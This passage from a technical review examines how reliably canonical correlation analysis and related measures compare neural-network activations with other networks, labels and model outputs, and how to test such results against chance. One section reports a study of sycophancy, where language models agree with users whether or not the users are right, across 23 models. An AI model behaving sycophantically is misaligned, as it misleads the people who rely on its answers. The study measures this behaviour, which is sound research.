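The number of samples per feature doesn't predict these results on its own. PWCCA did worse on the graph network than on the image network, although the graph network had four times as many samples per feature. No measure ranked first in every part of the benchmark. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The CCA family generally did worse than measures that compare similarities between items or rotate one representation onto the other.

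The benchmark has no results for the canonical ridge. The closest measure is GULP, which compares the predictions of ridge regressions fitted to two representations, but Klabunde and colleagues set its penalty to zero. Without a penalty, GULP depends only on the plain canonical correlations. It scored 0.28 on BERT's randomised labels, again no better than chance. A ridge would have fixed at least one practical problem. For some graph networks, the PWCCA software computed a covariance matrix with negative eigenvalues, which is impossible in exact arithmetic, and returned no score.

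### Sampling units instead of items

CCA scores rise when there are fewer items, but they can fall when there are fewer units. Kang and colleagues studied the effect of having few units because neuroscientists can record only a small share of the neurons in a brain area. When they held the items fixed and drew small samples of units, both CKA and CCA on ten principal components came out too low. A small sample of units distorts the principal components, especially those with low variance, because they mix with neighbouring components.

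Sampling only some of the units can reverse a ranking of models by CCA score. Kang and colleagues constructed an artificial "brain" and two models, with 200 items. The first model resembled the brain along the brain's three largest components, and the second resembled it more strongly but along the next three. The second model had the higher true CCA score, but with 30 sampled units the first scored higher.

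They also developed a correction that assumes the true variances follow a power law and estimates how much sampling has blurred each component. On artificial data with a true similarity of 1, it gave estimates close to 1 from only about 20 units. On recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, it raised the similarity estimates for the models they compared, but nobody knows the true values there.

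A researcher can avoid this bias by recording every unit of a language model, but it comes back if they keep only a random subset of units to get more samples per feature. Principal components computed from all the units reduce the number of features just as well without this bias, though they still depend on which items are in the evaluation set.

### Similar outputs without similar activations

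All these tests assume that networks trained in the same way should have similar activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true. It considers models whose logits are dot products between a final activation vector and one vector per possible answer, a class that includes GPT-style language models and ordinary classifiers. An established theorem shows that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final activations are related by an invertible linear transformation, provided that the activation vectors and the answer vectors each span the whole space. CCA would then find correlations of 1.

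Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical probabilities guarantee nothing of the kind. The proof constructs a counterexample:

1. Take a model whose activations form one cluster per answer, with each cluster close to that answer's vector.
2. Build a second model by rearranging the clusters, moving each answer's vector along with its cluster.
3. Lengthen the answer vectors in both models, which makes both more confident.

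Each model puts nearly all the probability on the same answer, so the difference between their output distributions shrinks towards zero. The activations don't change in step 3, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

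The divergence does not detect the rearrangement because it weights each answer by its probability. Two models may agree that a picture shows a truck but disagree about whether a ship or a horse is the next most likely answer. This disagreement barely affects the divergence when both answers are very unlikely. Nielsen and colleagues propose a different distance, based on how the log-probabilities vary, and prove that a small value does guarantee similar activations. The guarantee was too loose to apply to the networks they trained on CIFAR-10.

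Those networks had a final layer of only two dimensions, which made the clusters easy to plot. The truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was 0.55. Their divergence was about 1.1, so their outputs differed clearly even though they performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar activations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

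A low CCA score between two networks can therefore be correct. This makes layer matching a fairer test than the score itself, because it only requires the corresponding layer to be the most similar one. The theorem also affects which outputs to use in Y. A label for the top answer discards the differences among unlikely answers that logits preserve, so two models can have identical labels on every evaluation item and still have final activations with no close linear relation. Nobody has yet proved a comparable theorem for earlier layers.

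## Studies that relate activations to labels, logits and behaviour

A few studies have used CCA to relate a model's activations to something closer to an output than a second network's activations, such as class logits or labels for audio input. Others have used related methods to compare a model's activations with its behaviour. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether CCA can relate activations to outputs, although most used thousands of items.

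### Class logits in an image classifier

In an early example, Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of an image classifier trained on ImageNet with its logits for a fire engine and four breeds of dog, taking one logit at a time. The breeds were two similar terriers and two similar sled dogs. The correlation with the fire-engine logit rose earlier in the network than the correlations with the dog logits. Within each pair of similar breeds, the curves of correlation across layers nearly coincided.

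With one logit at a time, q is 1, so the canonical correlation is the correlation between the logit and its prediction from an ordinary linear regression on the layer's activations. The description of the test does not include the number of images, any penalty or a held-out score.

If every filter counts separately at every position, 256 filters on a 56-by-56 grid give p = 802,816 columns. Raghu and colleagues make the calculation feasible by applying a Fourier transform to each filter's grid. If the dataset includes every shifted copy of each image, activations at different spatial frequencies do not covary, and CCA can treat each frequency separately. A logit that stays the same when the image shifts has the same covariance with a filter at every position. It therefore covaries only with the zero frequency, which is the filter's average over the grid, so p falls to 256.

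Deeper layers of such networks usually have more filters, which raises the correlation expected by chance. With 10,000 images, 256 filters would give a correlation of about 0.16 with pure noise, and 2,048 filters would give about 0.45. If the set of images was small, chance may account for some of the rise through the network. The differences between classes are more reliable, because the correlation expected by chance is the same for all five logits at each layer. The matching curves for similar breeds are less informative than they look, because similar classes tend to have correlated logits, and regressions on two nearly identical outputs give nearly identical results.

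### Why the last layer always scores 1

For every class, curves like these must reach 1 at the end of the network, because the logits are weighted sums of the last layer's normalised activations. The correlation is also 1 for any weighted sum of logits, such as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". When Y consists of q logits, the number of canonical correlations equal to 1 is the rank of the centred Y.

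The weights in those sums are part of the model and apply to every new item, so the correlation of 1 is not due to overfitting. With more items than units, plain CCA normally recovers the weights exactly, and the held-out correlation is also 1. A permutation test would also give a tiny p-value. A researcher cannot tell from either check that the result follows from the architecture and would be the same for any behaviour.

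Using the activations from just before the normalisation changes little. Normalisation divides each item's activations by their overall size, which varies between items, so the logits are no longer exactly linear in these activations. If the resulting scale factor varies by 10 per cent around its mean, independently of the unscaled logit, the correlation is still at least 0.995 when the unscaled logit averages zero over the items. The correlation may fall to 0.89 when the unscaled logit's mean is five times its standard deviation.

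Yes/no labels have a lower ceiling. Suppose a model refuses whenever one logit exceeds another, and the difference between the two logits follows a normal distribution over the items. The activations then determine the label completely, but a weighted sum can only match the logit difference, and the label records nothing but its sign. If p is now the share of items that the model refuses and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, the highest possible correlation is φ / √(p(1 − p)):

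| Share of items refused | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.58 with a behaviour that occurs in one item out of ten may therefore be as strong as a linear relation can get. (The ceiling is higher if the logit differences form two separate clusters.)

The trivial result at the last layer is still useful for checking the method, because the true correlation there is 1 and any shortfall in the held-out score comes from the small sample and the penalty. For example, with 200 items and 4,096 uncorrelated units of equal variance, many sets of weights fit the logit perfectly on those items, and the set with the smallest norm has a held-out correlation of only about √(199/4096), or 0.22. Real layers have uneven variances and may do much better. But if a researcher's ridge fit scores 0.22 at the last layer, a score of 0.15 at an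 earlier layer does not mean that the relation there is weak.

### Speech models and spoken words

Speech researchers have used CCA to find out which layers of a model contain information about sounds and words. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings by identifying masked stretches of audio. They ran two main kinds of comparison with outside measurements:

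- They compared 150,000 short frames of audio with 80 acoustic features, which describe the energy in different frequency bands.
- They compared about 4,800 spoken words, covering 2,700 different words, with word embeddings. One set of embeddings, GloVe, comes from text and reflects meaning.

Pasad and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) as their score. It changes when the two tables swap places, so they averaged the scores from both directions. They fitted CCA and computed the scores on the same items. For phones (the individual sounds of speech) and word labels, they used mutual information instead of CCA.

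The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 768 units per layer, and the larger one has 1,024. With 4,800 independent items, chance alone would give root-mean-square canonical correlations of about 0.40 and 0.46 at these widths. The true chance level is somewhat higher because the items are not independent, since every repetition of a word has the same GloVe embedding.

The in-sample scores are too high, but the comparison between layers is more trustworthy because all the transformer layers of one model have the same width, so chance inflates their scores by similar amounts. Similarity to GloVe peaked at layers 7 and 8 of 12 in the small model, and at layers 14 to 16 of 24 in the large model. A separate test, which involved no fitting, compared the similarities between word representations with human judgements, and the large model agreed best with those judgements at layer 15.

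The next study adds regularisation and held-out scoring. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, examined eleven models and used CCA for the phone and word labels too. They took about 7,000 segments covering 39 phones, and another 7,000 or so covering 500 words. Each label became a column of ones and zeros. The procedure was:

1. Divide the segments into ten parts.
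2. Fit PWCCA on eight parts, with a ridge term added to each covariance matrix.
3. Choose the two ridge terms on the ninth part.
4. Score the result on the tenth.
5. Repeat with three different divisions of each of three samples, and average the nine scores.

That leaves about 5,600 segments for fitting, which gives these samples per feature:

| Labels | 768 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| 39 phones | 6.9 | 5.3 |
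| 500 words | 4.4 | 3.7 |

These sample sizes are far below the 50 samples per feature that Helmer and colleagues recommend for a true correlation of 0.3. With 500 words and 768 units, noise alone would push the largest in-sample correlation to about 0.63. Held-out scoring removes that inflation, but Pasad and colleagues report similar trends across layers with and without held-out scoring. This makes sense if chance raised the correlations for all layers in the 2021 study about equally.

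The layers that held the most phone and word information depended on how the model was trained. In wav2vec 2.0 and other models that reconstruct their own early audio features, the phone and word scores peaked in intermediate layers and fell towards the end. In models such as HuBERT, which predict categories derived from a middle layer, the scores stayed high until later layers. In untrained networks with the same architecture, used as a control, the representations changed little from layer to layer.

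They then compared the scores with task performance by training new classifiers on the activations of individual layers, for tasks such as speech recognition and working out what a speaker wants. Over ten pairings of task and model, the CCA word score ranked the layers much as task performance did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.90. An alternative ranking used the layer weights from a classifier trained on a weighted mixture of all the layers. Its mean correlation with performance was only 0.66, although the weights were learned from the task itself. For every task that depended on meaning, the best layer was among the top three by word score.

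This is the best evidence in the group that regularised CCA can give useful results with few samples per feature. However, each rank correlation is based on only about a dozen layers, because the researchers tested every other layer of the large models, and neighbouring layers are similar. The labels describe the model's input audio and the task scores come from newly trained classifiers, so neither is the speech model's own output. The phone score also did not predict some failures. Two of the last layers of the large wav2vec 2.0 model had a respectable phone score of 0.6, but speech recognisers trained on them did not converge.

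### Sycophancy in 23 language models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, applied CCA to a behaviour that matters to safety researchers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of whether the user is right. The study covers 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. (It also covers repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, but the detailed CCA comparisons concern sycophancy.) The analysis ran as follows:

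1. Take 6,678 responses from a public dataset of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and mark the passage in each that states its position.
2. Have each model read the responses, and average the activation of every feed-forward unit over the marked passage.
3. Fit a classifier with a lasso penalty to the labels, and keep the units whose activations point towards sycophancy. This left between 42 and 101 units per model.
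4. Reduce those units to the principal components that explain 90 per cent of their variance, about nine on average.
5. Run CCA between the components of every two models.

The two tables therefore come from two different models, and the study uses the behaviour labels only to choose units. The models also did not write the responses, so the activations show how they process sycophantic text, not how they produce it. The study regularises by truncation, without a ridge penalty. The scores are in-sample, and Wang and colleagues call them descriptive.

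They repeated the analysis with a second kind of measurement, which replaces each unit's activation with the size of its contribution to the layer's output. As a control, they also ran everything on equal numbers of randomly chosen units. The averages over all pairs of models were:

| Units | First correlation | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, activations | 0.938 | 0.515 |
| Random, activations | 0.667 | 0.222 |
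| Selected, contributions | 0.974 | 0.648 |
| Random, contributions | 0.817 | 0.233 |

The first canonical correlation between models from different companies is 0.97, but random units in the control reach 0.82, so most of the correlation does not depend on how the researchers chose the units. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single canonical correlation cannot show whether the models share a mechanism for sycophancy, and they put more weight on the mean.

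They suggest that random units score so highly because CCA picks the most favourable of many combinations in a finite sample. The sample is probably too large for this to be the main reason. For 6,678 responses, Wachter's formula gives a noise edge of only 0.24, even with 101 components on each side, the largest number possible here. Most of the responses come in pairs that answer the same prompt, and counting each pair as one item would raise the edge to about 0.34, still far below 0.67.

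The random units must therefore share real information, unless a few responses with extreme activations dominate the result. This information probably comes from the text. All the models process the same responses, which differ in length, topic and style, and almost any set of units will carry some information about these differences. The text can also confound the relation between activations and outputs. If long questions produce both distinctive activations and poor answers, CCA will find a strong relation on held-out items, even if the activations it picks out do not help produce the answers.

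The selection of units explains part of the remaining gap. The researchers chose units in both models that predict the same labels. If a weighted sum of the units in each model correlates with the label at 0.9, and the two sums have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The first canonical correlation is therefore almost certain to be high, whether or not the two models process sycophancy in the same way.

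The mean correlation separates selected from random units more clearly, but it depends on the number of components. If two models share only one direction, with a correlation of 0.9, the mean is 0.10 with nine components and 0.02 with forty. Random units may well need more components to reach 90 per cent of the variance, which would lower their mean even if they shared just as much. Giving both groups the same number of components would make the comparison fairer.

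The mean correlation between activations was 0.627 for models of the same family and 0.480 for models of different families. It was highest, at 0.754, between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. When contributions to the layer's output were used instead of activations, the means for same-family and different-family pairs were almost the same (0.677 and 0.639). None of these comparisons shows that the units cause sycophancy. Interventions are better evidence for that.

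### A model's own answers

Few studies compare a language model's activations with the same model's answers. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight models and 5,000 nouns. In one task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and chose the two most closely related to it. For each noun, 313 trials covered every other noun once. In the other task, the model freely named five related words, 126 times for each noun. The output matrix has a row for each noun and a column for each possible response, and its entries count how often the model gave that response to that noun.

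For 500,000 pairs of nouns, Schiekiera and colleagues compared how similar the two nouns were in the model's answers with how similar their activations were. This method is close to CKA and works with any number of columns. CCA would be useless on a table with 5,000 columns for 5,000 items, because it can find perfect correlations between such a table and any activation matrix.

The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choices and 0.18 for free associations. The researchers attribute the difference to the form of the answers, since forced choices all use the same set of words, while free associations draw on an open vocabulary and leave most output columns nearly empty. A small evaluation set would probably also benefit from having a few well-filled output columns instead of many sparse ones.

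The results also depended on what each row of X contained. The forced-choice correlation averaged 0.46 when the activations came from a prompt for the task and 0.35 when they were averages over 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun. The best-matching layer was about 30 per cent of the way through the network in the first case and about 72 per cent in the second.

A model's activations correlated more strongly with the average similarities from the other seven models (0.74) than with its own answers. As with the random units in the sycophancy study, much of the activations' content is common to any model that processes the same words.

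To test whether a model's answers added information specific to that model, Schiekiera and colleagues used ridge regression to predict how similar its activations were for pairs of nouns. They fitted the regression on pairs from 4,000 nouns, chose the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, and tested on pairs from the other 1,000 nouns. Similarities from the other models and from two older language models gave an average R² of 0.569. Adding the model's own answers raised it slightly, to 0.587.

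They also left out the count weighting they had used in the first analysis, because computing it would have required the test nouns. Test data can leak into CCA in the same way when a researcher centres the columns or computes principal components on all the items before splitting them.

### When activations and outputs change together

Another approach is to change the input and see whether activations and outputs change together. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* asked vision-language models to rate how concrete a word is, or how easily it brings an image to mind, and sometimes also showed them a blank image, random noise, or a photograph retrieved for the word.

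The CCA in this study compares the final-layer activations of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, with and without a picture. With ten components on each side, the 2,082 words in the concreteness test give about 104 samples per feature and a noise edge of 0.14, so overfitting is a minor concern even though the scores are in-sample. The canonical correlations stayed high with blank and noisy pictures but fell markedly with photographs, where the last few were close to zero.

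The model's ratings also changed, but not in step with the activations. The table gives the typical error of the concreteness ratings compared with human ones, on a five-point scale:

| Picture | All words | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.765 | 1.136 |
| Blank | 1.085 | 0.803 | 1.277 |
| Photograph (ImageNet) | 0.943 | 1.069 | 0.821 |

Photographs made the model's ratings worse for abstract words and better for concrete words, and slightly reduced the overall error. Blank pictures barely changed the activations but increased the error. A low canonical correlation therefore shows that the activations have changed, but not whether the answers got better or worse. The study used ridge regression rather than CCA to predict the human ratings from activations, and those predictions were worse when the model was given photographs.

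### How far these sample sizes are from a few hundred items

None of these studies fits regularised CCA between a language model's activations and its own outputs on a few hundred items. The speech study from 2022 has the regularisation and the held-out scores, and the word-association study has the model's own outputs. The sizes of the main CCA comparisons, using the narrower speech models and assuming 300 columns for GloVe, are:

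| Comparison | Items fitted | Columns | Samples per feature | Noise edge | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasad and colleagues (2021), GloVe | 4,800 | 768 + 300 | 4.5 | 0.62 | no |
| Pasad and colleagues (2022), phones | 5,600 | 768 + 39 | 6.9 | 0.45 | yes |
| Pasad and colleagues (2022), words | 5,600 | 768 + 500 | 4.4 | 0.63 | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, activations | 6,678 | about 9 + 9 | about 370 | 0.07 | no |
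| *Real Images, Worse Judgments* | 2,082 | 10 + 10 | 104 | 0.14 | no |

The speech study's procedure would be hard to copy with 200 items. It would use 160 for fitting, 20 for choosing the ridge terms and 20 for the final score. With 768 units and 39 phones, there would be about 0.2 fitting items per feature. Each phone would have about four examples in the fitting set, and at most 20 of the 39 phones could appear in the test set. With 20 test items, chance correlations go beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, compared with ±0.31 for the 40-item holdout set described earlier.

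## How to test a dependency against chance

A positive held-out correlation can still arise by chance. When a test set contains 60 independent items, an activation score and an output score with no relation to each other will correlate beyond ±0.25 about one time in twenty. Researchers also usually try several layers, numbers of components and penalties, and the largest of the resulting correlations can look like a real dependency even when all of them are due to chance.

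### Choosing the layer and the penalty

Suppose a researcher fits CCA at each of 32 layers, scores every layer on the same 60 held-out items, and reports the highest correlation. If no layer has any relation to the outputs and the 32 scores are independent, the highest will typically be about 0.27. Trying 20 combinations of components and κ at every layer gives 640 scores, and the highest will then typically be about 0.39 if they are also independent. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent and the highest chance correlation is smaller.

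Nested data splits prevent this inflation. As in the holdout procedure from the brain studies, the researcher first sets the test items aside in an outer split, then makes every choice using only the remaining items. Here those choices include the layer as well as the number of components and κ.

If the researcher rotates the outer split so that every item is in the test set once, they may select different layers in different rotations. The average score then describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any single layer. For example, if they select layer 14 in three rotations and layer 30 in two, an average of 0.40 combines results from both layers.

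### Shuffling the outputs

A permutation test measures the chance level directly. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each item's activations are paired with another item's outputs, and repeats the analysis. If m of K shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (m + 1)/(K + 1). Shuffling preserves the correlations among the units, the correlations among the outputs, and any extreme values. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* explains that permutation tests are popular because the classical significance formula needs strictly Gaussian data and is sensitive to outliers.

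After each shuffle, the test has to repeat every step that used the outputs, including the choice of layer. In the depression data of Dinga and colleagues, the first canonical correlation looked significant only when the test did not repeat the selection of brain connections.

Held-out correlation is a better score for a shuffle test than in-sample correlation, because it stays near zero when the data contain only noise. On a wide layer, plain CCA gives an in-sample correlation of 1 for the real data and for every shuffle, so the p-value is 1 whether or not a dependency exists. Adding a ridge penalty may hardly help.

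### Chance similarity between language and vision models

The most thorough use of permutation tests on network activations concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when one network processes text and the other images. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models would look more alike by chance.

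CKA's chance level grows with the width of the tables divided by the number of items. This happens because, for two unrelated tables of n items with d₁ and d₂ uncorrelated columns of variance one, the squared sample covariances between their columns add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, even though every true covariance is zero.

The second reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If there are M pairs of layers, the expected best match between unrelated networks can be as high as

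μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures its spread and C is a constant. This upper bound holds even when the layers of a network resemble one another.

The CCA family behaves differently as width grows. For unrelated tables, Gröger and colleagues found that the average canonical correlation peaks when the width is close to the number of items and then declines. Averaging n − 1 perfect correlations over more and more columns would produce this decline, so it isn't evidence that chance correlations have weakened. PWCCA instead rises towards its maximum. SVCCA hardly changed with width, because the researchers projected every layer onto a small, fixed number of directions. A 99 per cent variance threshold doesn't fix that number, so it may not give the same protection.

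Their correction works for any of these scores:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest value, T.
2. Shuffle the items of one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and record the highest value again.
3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of all the recorded values, including the real one, as the threshold τ.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

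Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between them. In simulations with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, the corrected score did not grow with depth. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best pair still left the score somewhat inflated.

The correction can be large. Suppose two layers each have 4,096 uncorrelated units, and their CKA with unlimited items would be 0.25. On 1,024 items, the raw CKA is about 0.85 and the chance level is about 0.80. The corrected score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which matches the value for unlimited items.

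Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 1,024 pairs of images and texts, with 204 pairings of a language model and a vision model. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. (The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairings.)

| Similarity measure | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that removes small-sample bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
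| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Share of ten nearest neighbours in common | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The apparent convergence largely disappears for the measures that compare whole representations, and SVCCA also loses its trend. The convergence remains for the measure that compares only which items are close to each other. The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA leaves room for some convergence. In the second row, a formula that corrects each comparison for small-sample bias still left a trend of 0.65, which suggests that picking the best layers caused much of the inflation.

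All 204 pairings remained significant on both kinds of measure, so the networks do resemble each other, but the evidence that the resemblance grows with capability weakened. Similarly, two layers may both pass a permutation test for CCA, but ranking them by their raw scores is unsafe if their chance levels differ.

A follow-up from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputes part of the interpretation. It points out that the nearest-neighbour measure differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring exact distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. This measure connects all the items by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two networks share.

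With the same correction and the same 204 pairings, this score also generally rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. At a fairly strict setting, only about 6 per cent of either score remained. This penalty lowers the scores partly by design, but the upward trend with capability also flattened. This suggests that networks are converging on which items are related, but much less on how far apart those items are.

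The two measures overlap more than their names suggest. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. Canonical correlations depend on numerical values as well as on which items are neighbours, so they belong with the measures for which the evidence of convergence is weak.

### Testing the second correlation and removing confounders

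Simple shuffling is valid for testing the first canonical correlation when the researcher has not removed any confounders. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) shows that it fails in two common situations, when the researcher tests later canonical correlations and when the researcher has removed confounders.

One is testing the second and later correlations. Shuffling destroys every relation between the tables, including the first one, whereas a test of the second correlation should take the first as given. The variance that the first pair of weighted sums has already explained gets mixed back into the shuffled data. The remedy of Winkler and colleagues has three steps:

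1. Run CCA and replace the columns of each table with its weighted sums. The wider table also has directions that none of its weighted sums use, and these have to stay in.
2. To test correlation k, drop the first k − 1 weighted sums from both tables, then shuffle and refit what remains.
3. Report the largest p-value found up to that point, so that a later correlation cannot be significant unless all the earlier ones are.

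In a simulation, each dataset had 100 rows of pure noise, with 16 columns on one side and 20 on the other. Simple shuffling gave at least one false positive in 18.3 per cent of datasets, compared with 4.7 per cent for the stepwise method. Omitting the unused directions in step 1 raised the rate to 91 per cent.

Some studies compare every correlation with the distribution of the first correlation in shuffled data. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* did this with 10,000 shuffles that preserved family relationships, and only the first correlation was significant. Winkler and colleagues show that this approach controls false positives but is too strict for later correlations, so the study could have missed a real one among them.

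The stepwise method relies on canonical correlations staying the same when columns are replaced with weighted sums, which no longer holds under a ridge penalty. Winkler and colleagues suggest that penalised CCA could in principle replace plain CCA in their algorithm, but they simulated only plain CCA, with and without principal components. On a small evaluation set, it seems safer to use the stepwise method on a few principal components, or to test only the first correlation of a ridge fit.

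The other situation arises when researchers regress confounders out of both tables and then shuffle the residuals. Removing R confounders leaves both tables in the same n − 1 − R dimensions. Having fewer dimensions raises chance correlations, but shuffling the rows of one table moves it out of the shared space and lowers them. With 100 items, 20 units, one output and 20 confounders, noise gives an expected R² of 0.25 before shuffling and 0.20 afterwards. The real data therefore look better than chance even when the tables are unrelated.

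Winkler and colleagues measured the false positive rate with 20 confounders and a nominal rate of 5 per cent:

| Rows | Shuffled residuals, 36 columns | Shuffled residuals, 10 components per side | Corrected method, 36 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.6% | 59.2% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 42.2% | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| 300 | 25.1% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 4.3% |

The corrected method converts the residuals into fewer rows, one for each remaining dimension, and shuffles those. Each new row mixes several items, so related items cannot be kept together. A variant drops a few items and keeps one row for each of the others, which allows related items to stay together. It also held the error rate near 5 per cent.

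### A test built on a ridge penalty

Li (2026), in *Adaptable Regularized CCA Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Random Vectors*, replaces shuffling with a formula for the chance distribution of a regularised statistic. The test from July 2026 works as follows:

1. Reduce the outputs to their first k principal components.
2. Split the activations into the part that these components predict linearly and the part that they do not.
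3. Compute a covariance matrix for each part, W₁ and W₂, divided by k and by n − 1 − k respectively.
4. Find the eigenvalues of W₁(W₂ + λI)⁻¹.

When the tables are independent, the predicted part is no larger than would be expected by chance. The ridge term λ keeps the inverse stable when there are more units than items. For k up to about 20, Li recommends summing the eigenvalues and comparing the standardised sum with a normal distribution. For larger k, the test compares only the largest eigenvalue with the Tracy–Widom distribution.

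The theory assumes that the items are independent, and that any relation is linear and involves the leading components of the outputs. It also requires the number of units to grow in proportion to the number of items, and the number of output columns to grow at least as fast. Five graded scores do not meet the condition on output columns, although this probably matters little for the summed version when all five are kept. The eigenvalues of the activations' noise covariance must also stay within fixed limits, a condition that is a poor fit for layers with huge outlier units.

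Li simulated datasets of 200 and 400 items, with 100 or 200 columns on each side. With 200 items and a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the summed version gave false positives in 5.5 to 8.3 per cent of datasets for k up to 20, and in as many as 14.2 per cent for k = 60. The largest-eigenvalue version's rate stayed between 1.5 and 5.2 per cent. After Li equalised the false-positive rates, the summed version detected real relations most often in every setting. An unregularised test lost power relative to the regularised ones as the total number of columns approached the number of items, which is good evidence that the ridge adds power there.

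These simulations don't come close to covering a language model's layer. A layer with 4,096 units tested on 300 items has about 14 units per item, whereas Li considers the estimates behind the largest-eigenvalue version accurate up to a ratio of about 5. Reworded prompts also break the assumption that items are independent. A researcher could find the chance distribution of Li's statistic by shuffling instead, keeping reworded versions of the same prompt together. Even then, a significant result would not show how well the activations predict the outputs for new items.

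### A protocol for 300 items from 60 templates

Consider an evaluation set of 60 templates with five wordings each, five graded outputs and a model with 32 layers. A nested analysis with a matching permutation test could run like this:

1. Divide the templates at random into five groups of 12. Each group of 60 items serves once as the test set, and the other 240 items are for training.
2. Divide the 48 training templates into four groups of 12. Fit every combination of layer, number of components and κ on three of the groups and score it on the fourth, rotating through all four.
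3. Refit the combination with the highest average validation score on all 48 templates, and compute the first canonical correlation on the test items.
4. Average the five test correlations.
5. Shuffle the outputs by template. The five output rows of a template move together, in the same order, to another template.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the shuffled data, with the same groups, for 999 shuffles. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that match or beat the real average, divided by 1,000.

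Shuffling single items instead would understate how large a correlation can arise by chance. If activation and output scores were unrelated, 60 independent test items would give a correlation beyond ±0.25 one time in twenty, but these 60 come from only 12 templates. Suppose two wordings of the same template have activation scores that correlate at 0.9 and output scores that correlate at 0.8. By the survey-statistics correction used earlier, the 60 items are then equivalent to about 15 independent ones. Chance correlations would go beyond ±0.25 about a third of the time, and the one-in-twenty threshold would rise to about ±0.50. If the output scores of two wordings correlate at only 0.2, the 60 items are equivalent to about 35 independent ones, and the threshold is about ±0.33.

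Averaging over the five test sets narrows the range again, to roughly ±0.23 in the first case. The five scores are not quite independent because their training sets overlap, but the shuffled data are split the same way, so comparing against them accounts for this.

Templates must also be interchangeable. If some have three wordings and others have five, the researcher should swap outputs only between templates with the same number of wordings. If the templates come from several sources that differ in difficulty, the researcher should shuffle only within each source, or a difference between sources will count as a relation between activations and outputs.

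The amount of computation is manageable. With 20 settings per layer, one run takes 12,800 inner fits, and 999 shuffles take almost 13 million. But shuffling the outputs does not change the activations, so the principal components of each training set need to be computed only once. Choosing among eight layers and five settings would cut the number of fits by a factor of 16 and lower the score achievable by chance.

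### Whether the weights are stable

A significant correlation can have unstable weights, as it did in the Human Connectome Project data. Two nearly identical units are enough to cause this. If they correlate at 0.98, one fit can put all its weight on the first unit and another can put all its weight on the second. The two sets of weights are then at right angles, but the fits' predictions still correlate at 0.98, so both would pass the same held-out test.

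Comparing split halves can reveal such instability. The researcher fits the model separately on two sets of 30 templates, at the same layer, and compares the weights, loadings and weighted sums. Canonical weights have an arbitrary sign, so the researcher may need to flip the signs in one fit. The pairs can also change order, so that the first pair in one half matches the second in the other. Each half has only 150 items, so some disagreement is likely even if a fit to all 300 would be fairly stable.

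Split-half agreement also needs a chance level, because a heavy penalty pulls the weights towards the first principal component. In the earlier example, where that component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, the weights from two fits to pure noise typically have a cosine between 0.3 and 0.4. Repeating the split-half comparison with shuffled outputs shows how much agreement comes from the activations alone.

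Any resampling should start from the raw tables. Dinga and colleagues note that the original depression study tested the stability of its patient groups by resampling only after it had selected the brain connections and run CCA. The test therefore could not detect instability in those two steps, which were both very unstable in Dinga and colleagues' own data.

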